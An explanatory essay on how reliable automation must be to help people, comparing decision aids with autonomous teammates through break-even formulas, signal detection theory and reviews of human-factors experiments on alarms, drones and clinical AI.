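# How reliable automation must be to help: autonomous teammates compared with decision aids

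## Decision aids, autonomous teammates and reliability thresholds

Automation can advise a person, who then decides, or it can do part of the work itself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often estimate that advice must be at least about 70 percent reliable to be worth having. For a machine that does its own share of a joint task, one line of US Air Force research put the threshold above 90 percent. If both figures are right, a machine that is correct 80 percent of the time would help a person by giving advice but hinder them by doing part of the work, and the reason for this difference is not obvious.

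### The two roles

A decision aid is automation that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leaves the decision and the action to them. In a car's collision alert, for example, a sensor measures the gap to the car in front, and a tone sounds if software calculates that the gap is closing too fast. The driver may brake, swerve or ignore the tone.

An autonomous teammate decides and acts on its own share of a joint task without step-by-step supervision, and its work and the person's affect each other. For example, a dispatcher in a freight yard might direct most of the trucks while a software agent routes the rest without asking. Both use the same lanes. When the agent sends a truck down a lane the dispatcher planned to use, the dispatcher has to hold or reroute something. When the dispatcher changes plans, that disrupts the agent's routes in the same way.

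Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a way to classify automated systems. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They assumed that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree.

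| Stage | Collision alert | Routing agent in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensor measures gap and closing speed | Agent reads the position of every truck |
| Analysing it | Software estimates the time left | Agent predicts where paths will cross |
| Choosing an action | Driver | Agent, for its own trucks |
| Carrying it out | Driver | Agent, for its own trucks |

Some aids extend into the third stage, as when a navigation app proposes a turn but the driver still turns the wheel. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* illustrates how finely designers can separate advice from action. Each participant monitored four software agents that searched for targets, under four conditions. In the manual condition, the agents detected objects and the person identified them. In the advice condition, an agent suggested what the object was. In the consent condition, it marked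 the object's type and the person confirmed or changed the mark. With all three, the person made the final decision before anything took effect. In the veto condition, the agent's mark stood unless the person changed it. The person's job therefore shifted from approving decisions to catching bad ones, which is most of the difference between an aid and a teammate.

Carrying out actions is not enough to make a machine a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot trusts the autopilot with his life but treats it as part of the controls, setting heading and altitude much as he would choose a floor in an elevator. They suggest that the same pilot would strongly resist flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of his human wingman. He can easily verify what the autopilot does, but with the drone he has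 to give up control and believe that it will back him up. This is a thought experiment and they report no pilots' answers, but it illustrates a further requirement for teammates, that each depends on what the other does next.

This kind of interdependence recurs in the research literature. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) reviewed the empirical work in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* and found 76 articles that fitted their definition, in which people and autonomous agents work interdependently toward a common goal, and the agent has its own role or tasks and some power to direct its own behaviour. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese phrases the last condition as "a significant degree of agency", which leaves room to disagree about how much is significant. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also makes interdependence the central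 concern in designing machines that work with people.

Some definitions are stricter. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, uses "teaming" only for the most interdependent collaboration, and only when it includes social bonding. The looser definition is enough for questions of reliability, because a bad route causes the dispatcher the same trouble whether or not the dispatcher has bonded with the agent.

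### What working together demands

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest account of what a machine would need to be a good teammate. It begins with people and names four requirements for joint activity.

The first is what they call a Basic Compact, an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver who breaks the usual compact of the road to rush someone to hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers. The parties must also be predictable to one another, so that each can plan around what the others will do. They must be directable, meaning that each can change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change. Finally, they need common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them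 understand each other's signals, and they have to keep maintaining it. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a member of his staff because he couldn't see whether the man had noticed it.

These four factors affect how much harm a given error rate does, though none of them is reliability in the ordinary sense. Klein and colleagues describe automation that corrects for uneven lift when ice forms on a wing. The crew can't see these corrections and may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared, even though the automation has made no error that anyone would count.

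Coordination also takes time and energy, because teammates have to send signals, monitor their partners and stay predictable. An autonomous teammate helps only if its benefits outweigh this effort, whereas a silent collision alert requires very little of it. This is some reason to expect, even before looking at any data, that teammates need to be more reliable than decision aids, although we can't infer from it whether the gap should be two percentage points or twenty.

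### The dispute over the word

In 2004, long before software could discuss a plan in ordinary language, Klein and colleagues doubted that any existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. The best they could imagine was an agent that belonged to a team as a young child or a novice might. One of their worries still applies, which is that an agent that adapts more may be harder to predict, and people may then be reluctant to adapt to it.

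Enthusiasm for calling AI systems "teammates" has grown. Sarkar (2023) recalls delegates at the 2022 CHI conference on human-computer interaction hailing AI systems as teammates and speaking of partnerships with them. Some researchers think this is a mistake. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, calls the stock image of a human hand shaking a robot's archaic and misguided, and wants people to steer AI toward their own values instead of accepting control by algorithms they cannot see. In a book extract, *Hitting the Books*, he asks whether designers can deliver on the promise of a perfect teammate or will mislead and disappoint users. This concern bears directly on reliability because people who expect an AI teammate to catch and report its own mistakes have less reason to check its work.

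The defenders mostly reply that a teammate need not resemble a person. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put the question to fellow members of a human-factors society's online forum and mentioned search-and-rescue dogs as the standard example of a teammate without human abilities. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University answered that it may be better to think of machine teammates as another species. She said "teammate" implies different roles, interdependence and a common goal, and does not put the machine in control. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University objected to "tool" as well, because it hides how a machine that draws inferences changes the thinking of the people who use it. Christopher Miller, a researcher at a technology firm, pointed out that users already treat complicated machines socially. He blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame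 a robot when it does something harmful.

Miller is probably right about blame, but that does not mean people regard the robot as an equal. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), sponsored by the Air Force Research Laboratory, favours treating human and AI as a team because this makes designers consider how the roles fit together and how the members will communicate. Cooke, Miller and McNeese all sat on the committee that wrote the report, so its conclusion is hardly independent of the views above. However, the report says that the human should generally have authority over the AI, for both ethical and practical reasons.

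The committee expected human-AI teams to outperform people or machines alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its input, and exert control in time. It noted that three decades of research show that people struggle to monitor complex automation, misunderstand what it is doing, lose track of the situation, and let their manual skills decay.

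Much of this disagreement is about the label "teammate", and both sides want people to stay in charge. When judging how reliable a system must be, it seems safer to ignore the label and consider who chooses, who acts, and how soon the person can tell that something has gone wrong, because two systems sold as "AI teammates" may differ on all three.

### What a reliability figure counts

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation does what it should, under a stated definition of error. The definition matters because an alerting system can signal a danger that is absent (a false alarm) or fail to signal one that is present (a miss), and a single percentage does not distinguish between the two.

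In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 situations in which its alert might sound, and 50 of them are dangerous. An alert that never sounds is right in 950 cases, so it is 95 percent reliable but useless. A second alert catches 45 of the 50 dangers but also sounds in 95 of the 950 safe situations. It is right in 900 cases, or 90 percent, and any sensible driver would prefer it. Still, of the 140 times it sounds, only 45 are for a real danger, fewer than one in three.

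False alarms and misses affect the driver differently. Compliance means acting when the automation signals or proposes something, and a driver who has heard 95 false alarms has good reason to respond more slowly to the next tone. Reliance means holding back from one's own checks while the automation is silent or working, and misses give the driver reason to rely less and watch the road more closely when no alert sounds. A driver may reasonably do one without the other, for instance by braking at every tone from an alert that seldom gives false alarms while never trusting it to catch everything.

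Both responses depend on more than the error rate. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with a planner that proposed new routes for an unmanned aircraft. Compliance doubled when participants could see the reason for the proposed change, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared.

With a teammate, the balance shifts toward reliance. The routing agent in the freight yard sends trucks without sounding a tone or requesting approval. The dispatcher who relies on it looks elsewhere, so a bad route or a truck left standing goes uncorrected until someone notices. It is also less clear what to count as an error. If one route in ten conflicts with another truck, the agent is 90 percent reliable when every conflict counts, but it may score above 99 percent when only collisions count, because the dispatcher keeps stepping in. Comparing a 70 percent figure for alerts with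 a 90 percent figure for agents therefore assumes that the researchers counted comparable things.

### Three different thresholds

People who ask how reliable automation must be may have any of three thresholds in mind.

Break-even reliability is the level at which people using the automation perform exactly as well as the human-only baseline, which is the same people doing the same task without it. Below that level, the automation makes their performance worse. The break-even level depends on the people as much as on the machine. For example, an alert that is right 80 percent of the time might help a tired driver but only distract a rested one. It also depends on the measure of performance, such as speed, accuracy or the number of trucks processed at a gate.

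The level of reliability that users will accept can be above or below the break-even point. A driver annoyed by an alert's tone may switch it off even though it would, on balance, have prevented accidents. Another may keep an alert that makes his driving worse because he feels safer with it on. Better performance doesn't guarantee acceptance either. The pilot in the example from Lyons and colleagues balks at the drone without being told anything about its error rate, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people often find working with AI less meaningful and less motivating than working with another person.

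A regulator or a safety case sets the third level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This level depends on how much harm the authority will tolerate, and it may well be far above break-even. Suppose the routing agent lets the yard move more trucks per hour than the dispatcher could alone, but causes one extra collision a month. The agent has passed break-even on throughput, but a safety inspector would still refuse it, and might reasonably set a limit on collisions alone instead of an overall reliability percentage.

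The figures of about 70 percent and above 90 percent are both claims about the reliability at which automation breaks even. Dispatchers could still switch off a teammate that is 92 percent reliable, or an inspector could ban it from the yard, even if it exceeds the higher figure.

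## How the break-even point is calculated

A machine that does part of the work is worth having when its correct actions gain more than its errors and the effort of watching it cost. To turn this into a threshold, take the human-only baseline as zero. Let S be the average gain from a correct action, K the average loss from a wrong one, and m the cost of watching the machine, per case. K includes any damage and the time someone spends undoing the action and redoing the work. If the machine is right in a share r of cases, its average benefit per case is

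rS − (1 − r)K − m

The machine helps when this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for r gives the break-even reliability, r*:

r* = (K + m) / (S + K)

In the freight yard, suppose that a good route from the software agent saves the dispatcher 10 minutes, a bad one takes 15 minutes to untangle, and the dispatcher spends 1 minute per route watching the agent. The agent then breaks even when 16/25, or 64 percent, of its routes are good. If a bad route instead blocks a gate and wastes 90 minutes, the break-even point rises to 91/100, or 91 percent, even though the agent's role is the same.

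If watching the machine takes no time or effort, the odds of success at break-even, r*/(1 − r*), equal K/S, the loss from an error divided by the gain from a success. A threshold of 70 percent therefore implies that an error loses about 2.3 times what a success gains, and 90 percent implies nine times. Anyone who proposes either figure as a general rule for machines that act is assuming the corresponding ratio, whether or not they state it.

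Time spent watching the agent raises the break-even point most when a bad route wastes little time. Each extra minute of watching per route raises it by four percentage points if a bad route wastes 15 minutes, but by only one point if it wastes 90. If watching takes the full 10 minutes that a good route saves, even a perfect agent only breaks even. However, a dispatcher who watches more closely also catches bad routes sooner. If watching for three minutes per route instead of one cuts the time lost to a bad route from 90 minutes to 40, the break-even point falls from 91 to 86 percent. The extra two minutes save more time than they take if the agent is right less than 96 percent of the time.

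The formula uses averages, which are hard to estimate when the worst errors are rare. If most bad routes lose 5 minutes but one in a hundred causes a collision that loses 1,000, the average loss is about 15 minutes and break-even is 64 percent, as before. After a month's trial without a collision, an evaluator would estimate the average loss at 5 minutes and break-even at 40 percent.

### Costs of misses and false alarms

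Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. Their method needs the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, the benefit of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones, and the probability that a failure occurs.

These inputs can make the less reliable option the better choice. Suppose the 90 percent reliable collision software from the earlier example could brake the car by itself, and in 1,000 situations it missed 5 dangers and braked needlessly 95 times. Suppose a driver alone would miss 10 dangers and brake needlessly 19 times, and so be right 97 percent of the time. The software has 5 fewer misses but 76 more needless stops, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a needless stop.

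That comparison assumes that either the person or the automation makes the whole response. With a decision aid, both assess the same case, so the calculation has to account for what the person already knows.

### Advice that a person can reject

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains that pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard an instruction when they are sure it is wrong, as the system sometimes issues unnecessary ones. A wrong instruction does serious harm only if the pilots believe it, since rejecting it takes just a moment's attention.

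The break-even formula needs two more terms to cover this. Let u be the share of correct recommendations that improve on what the person would otherwise have done, and b the share of wrong ones that make it worse. The threshold becomes

r* = (bK + m) / (uS + bK)

Suppose the yard's software now only proposes routes, with the same stakes as in the high-loss case above: 10 minutes gained when its advice improves a route, 90 lost when its advice spoils one, and 1 minute to consult it. If half of its good proposals improve on the dispatcher's own plan and the dispatcher accepts one bad proposal in ten, break-even is 10/14, or 71 percent, compared with 91 percent when the agent acted alone. If the dispatcher accepts half of the bad proposals, break-even rises to 92 percent, slightly worse than letting the agent act alone. An aid's threshold is lower because the person can tell good advice from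 bad, so the aid should lose that advantage when the person has no time or no independent evidence to judge with.

An ideal user never loses from informative advice, apart from the time and effort of consulting it, because they could always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that, for common measures of loss such as squared error, the benefit of an AI's advice equals the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The value of the added knowledge is never negative, so advice makes people perform worse only when the penalty is larger.

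A machine's advice can be much more or less useful than its performance on its own would suggest. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5 percent chance that the patient is ill, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83 percent. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate and still add almost nothing to what the expert already knows.

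### Pooling the evidence

Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate the best performance a person and an aid could achieve together. It measures how well an observer tells two states apart, such as danger and safety, as sensitivity, or d'. This is the hit rate (the share of dangers the observer reports) minus the false alarm rate, after both are converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d' of zero means the observer does no better than guessing. If the two states are equally common and the observer favours neither answer, being right 70 percent of the time corresponds to a d' of about 1.05, and 80 percent to about 1.68.

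Suppose two observers make independent errors, and each reports how strong the evidence looks instead of just answering yes or no. The best rule weights each report by that observer's sensitivity, and gives

d' team = √(d' human² + d' aid²)

By Pythagoras' theorem, the combined sensitivity is the long side of a right triangle whose short sides are the two separate sensitivities. O'Brien and Feldman apply the same rule in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* to four gauges that each give a noisy reading of whether a system is failing. Each gauge has a sensitivity (d') of 0.649, and the four together have twice that, 1.298. For a person who is 80 percent correct and an aid that is 70 percent correct, the formula gives a combined d' of 1.98, or 84 percent correct, so the aid improves the result even though it is less accurate than the person.

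A yes-or-no cue gives less information because it doesn't show whether the machine was nearly certain or barely over its threshold. The best response is to require less evidence of one's own after a yes and more after a no. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the rule for how much to adjust when both kinds of error are equally bad. For the collision alert, safe situations outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so a driver without the alert should brake only if their own evidence favours danger by more than 19 to 1. After a tone, the odds are 95 safe to 45 dangerous, so the driver needs evidence of only about 2 to 1. After silence, they need 171 to 1. An ideal driver would therefore benefit substantially from this alert despite its many false alarms.

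In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), Meyer and Kuchar estimated how much accuracy is lost when an aid gives only a yes-or-no cue. Their approximation, reproduced in *Online Supplement 1* to a later psychology article, subtracts 0.3 × d' human × d' aid from the sum under the square root. It assumes that the designer has chosen the aid's threshold to suit the person and the aid together. In the example above, accuracy falls from 84 to about 82 percent, which is still better than the person alone.

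Bartlett and McCarley also describe cruder ways to combine two judgements. The table applies some of them to the same person and aid, again assuming that their errors are independent and the two states are equally common.

| How the person uses the aid | Accuracy with a 70 percent aid | Aid's break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Pools graded evidence ideally | 84 percent | Anything better than guessing |
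| Uses a yes-or-no cue ideally | About 82 percent | Anything better than guessing |
| Always follows whichever party is better | 80 percent | Never does worse than alone |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 75 percent | 80 percent |
| Follows the aid 70 percent of the time, matching its reliability | 73 percent | 80 percent |

So the same person with the same aid could have a break-even point anywhere from 50 to 80 percent, depending on how they use it. Real users fall well short of the ideal. With a 93 percent reliable aid, participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments came closest to the two least efficient of seven models.

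Two observers gain less from pooling their judgments when their errors are correlated. If they are equally sensitive and their errors have a correlation of ρ, pooling multiplies their d' by at most √(2/(1 + ρ)). The maximum gain is 41 percent when their errors are independent, 15 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods modelled a person and an automated alarm as partly correlated channels and found that the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best one for the pair. This is a problem for suppliers, who usually tune and test an alarm before anyone has worked with it.

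### Work in series and second looks

A decision aid gives a person a second look at the same question, while an autonomous teammate often does a different part of a job that succeeds only if both parts do. Suppose the person and the automation are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. If both must be right, the job succeeds 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If one right answer is enough and someone always recognises it, the job succeeds 99 percent of the time, because both are wrong in only 1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1).

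The benefit of a second look depends on how often the pair recognises the right answer when the two parties disagree. Both parties are right in 81 percent of cases, and exactly one is right in another 18 percent. If q is the share of those disagreements that the pair settles correctly, overall accuracy is 81 + 18q percent. Settling them all correctly gives 99 percent. Settling them by coin toss gives 90 percent, which is no better than either party alone, and the second look is harmful if the pair does worse than that.

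The standard is different when work is done in series, because every step has to succeed. Suppose one person used to do both halves of the job at 90 percent each, for 81 percent overall. If a machine takes over one half, it must also reach 90 percent to keep the overall rate at 81 percent. A teammate therefore has to match the person it replaces or save enough time to make up for the lower quality, whereas an ideal user can benefit from advice that is far less accurate than their own judgement. A teammate would thus need to be more reliable than a decision aid even if errors did equal harm in both roles, and the gap would be wider where the person does the work very well. In longer chains the overall success rate falls further, to 35 percent for ten steps at 90 percent each.

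Many real teams fall between these two arrangements. If the dispatcher can see a bad route in time and change it, the agent's work gets a second look. Correlated errors also have opposite effects in the two arrangements. If each party is 90 percent reliable and both fail on the same days, the success rate rises from 81 to 90 percent when both must succeed, but falls from 99 to 90 percent when one can correct the other.

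### When the pair beats either party alone

Even when a machine has passed break-even, it might do better alone than with a person. Researchers use the term complementarity, or synergy, for cases where the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. Two papers from 2026 give conditions for it.

Amin and colleagues concentrate on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They assume that the person treats the AI's advice as independent of their own knowledge, and so counts the shared part twice. If overlap is below one half, any informative AI helps such a person. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person worse, and it has to reach a certain precision before it helps. (Precision here is the inverse of the variance of a source's error.)

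For example, suppose the person's own evidence and the background knowledge everyone starts with each have a precision of 1, and the person already knows two-thirds of what the AI uses. The AI then does harm if its precision is below about 0.67. Between about 0.67 and 1.11, the assisted person does best, and above that the AI does better alone. If the person already knows three-quarters or more of what the AI uses, and the other values stay the same, there is no range in which the assisted person does best.

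Under these assumptions, the AI alone always eventually outperforms a person using it, provided the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better. That result depends on the double counting, because an ideal user would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real fields to future work, so designers cannot yet apply their thresholds.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, assume much less about how people think. They record only whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were right. If the final decision follows the person and the AI whenever they agree, only their disagreements can make the pair more or less accurate than either alone. To beat the person alone, the AI must lead the person to correct a wrong judgement more often than to abandon a right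 one. This is the break-even condition for an aid, with all errors counted equally. To beat the AI alone, the person must overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. The pair achieves synergy only if both conditions hold.

They checked these conditions against seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. The AI's accuracy ranged from 70 to 83 percent. In all seven, clinicians were more accurate after seeing the AI's output, so on accuracy alone every aid had passed break-even. In the study of heart traces, for instance, clinicians' accuracy rose from 59 to 66 percent with an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. However, looking at a case twice may account for some of the improvement, and five of the seven datasets used a simulated AI.

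The assisted clinicians also beat the AI in only three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians to begin with, and the clinicians seem to have lost more by ignoring its good advice than by following its bad advice. In the study of knee scans, when the radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer 238 times and switched only 46 times. When the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologist gave up the right answer in 21 of 223 cases. The other three studies have the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead suspect a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

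## Decision aids that help at moderate reliability

The 70 percent figure for decision aids comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled 35 comparisons from 20 earlier studies. Each compared people using an alert or diagnosis that was sometimes wrong with a human-only baseline. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line relating the aid's effect on performance to its reliability, and the line crossed zero effect at 70 percent reliability.

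### How the 70 percent figure was calculated

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method in detail. A study qualified only if the person could see all the data the aid used. It also needed an unaided condition, at least one imperfect aid, enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, and users who knew the aid could be wrong. The 70 percent figure therefore applies to aids that give a second opinion on evidence the person already has. An aid with better sensors than the user's eyes might be worth having at a much lower reliability.

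Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because performance was significantly better or worse than at another reliability level that already differed from the baseline. Reliability accounted for 41 percent of the variation in these scores. The reliability at which aids went from hurting performance to helping it had a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, and people tended to keep the aid's errors from affecting their other tasks.

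The scoring discards a lot of information. An aid that does moderate harm would probably score −1 in an experiment with 200 participants but 0 in one with 12. The line therefore shows where significant benefits and significant harms balance, which may not be where the average effect is zero.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect, measured in standard deviations. They counted 16 studies in the original synthesis, not 20, and kept only nine of them, mostly because the others lacked a usable comparison with an unaided condition. With three more studies added, they had 34 comparisons, and the line that fitted them best was

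effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Performance rises by about 0.7 standard deviations for every ten percentage points of reliability, and the break-even point is 65 percent reliability. The 95 percent interval for the break-even point is very wide, from 39 to 72 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treated all 34 comparisons as independent although many came from the same experiment.

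A more serious problem is that only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from Wickens and Dixon's own research group and used similar flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing to estimate. In seven of the studies in their table, participants did only the aided task, and every effect was positive, at reliabilities from 67 to 98 percent.

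Wickens and his colleagues did not always give the same figure. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite the synthesis among other work and put the threshold at around 75 percent. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it, as happened in the group's flying experiments.

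### Flying a drone with an unreliable alarm

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each participant flew a simulated drone along a series of routes, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Some had an automated aid that warned them of failures. With the less reliable aids, participants were worse at detecting failures when the aid gave more false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed more failures. Dixon and Wickens took this as a sign that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

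Rein and colleagues calculated that the 64 percent reliable aids left performance between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations below the baseline. Even an 80 percent reliable aid did not help. Its two effects were −0.33 and −0.02, although neither was statistically significant. A line through the average effects at each reliability level reaches zero at about 87 percent. That figure is extrapolated from small samples and deserves little weight, but this experiment does not support break-even at 70 percent.

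In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to measure where people were looking, which Dixon and Wickens had had to infer. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that the experimenters called 60 percent reliable, because each made four errors over the ten failures in the experiment. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The experimenters told pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

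Some failures happened while the pilot was simply flying (low workload), and others while the pilot was inspecting a target through the drone's camera (high workload).

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60 percent, mostly false alarms | 60 percent, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
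| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

At low workload, both imperfect alarms cut pilots' response time by more than half. At high workload, the same alarms made pilots miss far more failures than pilots with no alarm did. The break-even reliability for response time was therefore below 60 percent at low workload, but at high workload it was above 60 percent for both response time and detection. The percentages are rough because each group had about ten pilots and each pilot faced ten failures, but the difference between low and high workload is large.

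The eye-tracking data help explain the delays. Busy pilots whose alarm often gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, almost as long as pilots without an alarm took to notice a failure. They then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group checking that the failure was real. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked within four seconds when it did sound. However, they spent more time watching the gauges than pilots without an alarm, and were no better at detecting failures. They also found fewer ground targets, 61 percent compared with 89 percent for pilots without an alarm, though the differences between groups on this task could be due to chance.

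Three or four errors per pilot is few compared with the number participants faced in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials that counted. One group's aid caught all of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Another group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Each aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent.

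Participants with no aid had a sensitivity (d') of 3.03 at detecting failures. Sensitivity fell to 2.61 with the aid that missed failures, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 2.04 with the aid that gave false alarms, a significant drop. Joystick tracking was also worse with these aids. The average error was 182 with the aid that missed failures and 243 with the one that gave false alarms, compared with between 98 and 131 for the groups with no aid or a perfect one. The students who received many false alarms tracked worse even while the aid was silent, although its silence always meant that there was no failure. The false alarms had therefore reduced their reliance on the aid as well as their compliance with it.

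Misses are not always preferable to false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested a warning of approaching aircraft that was about 75 percent reliable. In one experiment it made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and in another it made four false alarms for each miss. Pilots complied less with the second version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at their other task. In that version 42 of 58 alarms (72 percent) were true, compared with 40 of 72 (56 percent) for the students with the hard-to-read gauge. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people may well tolerate a moderate number of false alarms and lose patience when nearly half of all alarms are false.

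### How good people are without the aid

Without an aid, the students in the gauge experiment had a d' of 3.03, which corresponds to being right about 94 percent of the time when half the trials contain failures. The experimenters gave them an aid that was far less accurate than they were. If the students had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with it, their accuracy would have fallen to 77 percent, halfway between their own and the aid's. Instead, it fell to roughly 90 percent with the aid that missed failures and 85 percent with the one that gave false alarms, so they discounted the bad advice considerably but didn't ignore it.

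This suggests comparing an aid's reliability with the person's own accuracy instead of with a fixed 70 percent. If people settle disagreements with the aid by coin toss, an aid that is 75 percent accurate will improve the decisions of someone who is 60 percent accurate and worsen those of someone who is 95 percent accurate.

Decision aids may also have benefits other than accuracy. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, asked 36 students to decide whether the vehicle in each image was a passenger vehicle. In three of the four conditions, software had already selected the images as showing passenger vehicles, and it was right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The experimenters told participants which accuracy rate to expect. Participants could press a key to accept the software's answer, or look at the image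 and decide for themselves.

The students were about 96 percent accurate without the software and stayed between 95 and 97 percent with it, so any benefit had to come from saving time or effort. They took an average of 32.8 seconds to complete the 30 images unaided, 33.0 with the 50 percent reliable software, 31.3 with the 70 percent version and 27.1 with the 90 percent version. Only the last was significantly faster than working unaided. A line fitted to the changes in time crossed zero at 54 percent reliability, and one fitted to workload ratings crossed at 57 percent. Xu and colleagues therefore put the threshold at about 55 percent.

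That figure depends heavily on the order of the conditions. Every participant did the unaided condition first, so some of the later improvement could be practice. If practice alone made people two seconds faster, the line for time would cross zero at 68 percent instead of 54. Reliability also has a narrower meaning here than in the drone experiments. It is the share of selected images that showed passenger vehicles, and participants never saw the vehicles the software failed to select.

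The other extreme is tasks that people find slow or difficult without help, such as searching a cluttered display. Rein and colleagues include a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes in which a 75 percent reliable aid improved performance by 1.0 and 1.8 standard deviations on two measures. In another, by Galster and colleagues, a 67 percent reliable aid improved performance by about three standard deviations. Rein and colleagues don't report how accurate the unaided searchers were, so we can't be sure that the difficulty of searching without help explains the difference. It is plausible, though, because a good cue can save the person from examining most of the display, while a bad one may waste only a glance.

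### Why percent correct misleads for rare events

Most of these experiments made the target events common so that participants would see enough of them in an hour. Real failures and collisions are rare, so a much larger share of alarms would be false in practice, even if the aid worked the same way.

An alarm that detects 90 percent of dangers (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90 percent of safe situations (its specificity) is 90 percent reliable whether dangers are rare or common, but when they are rare, most of its alarms are false. If 1 percent of situations are dangerous, 10,000 situations include 100 dangers, of which the alarm detects 90. It also sounds in 990 of the 9,900 safe situations, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8 percent, are true. If half the situations were dangerous, as in many laboratory tasks, 90 percent of its alarms would be true.

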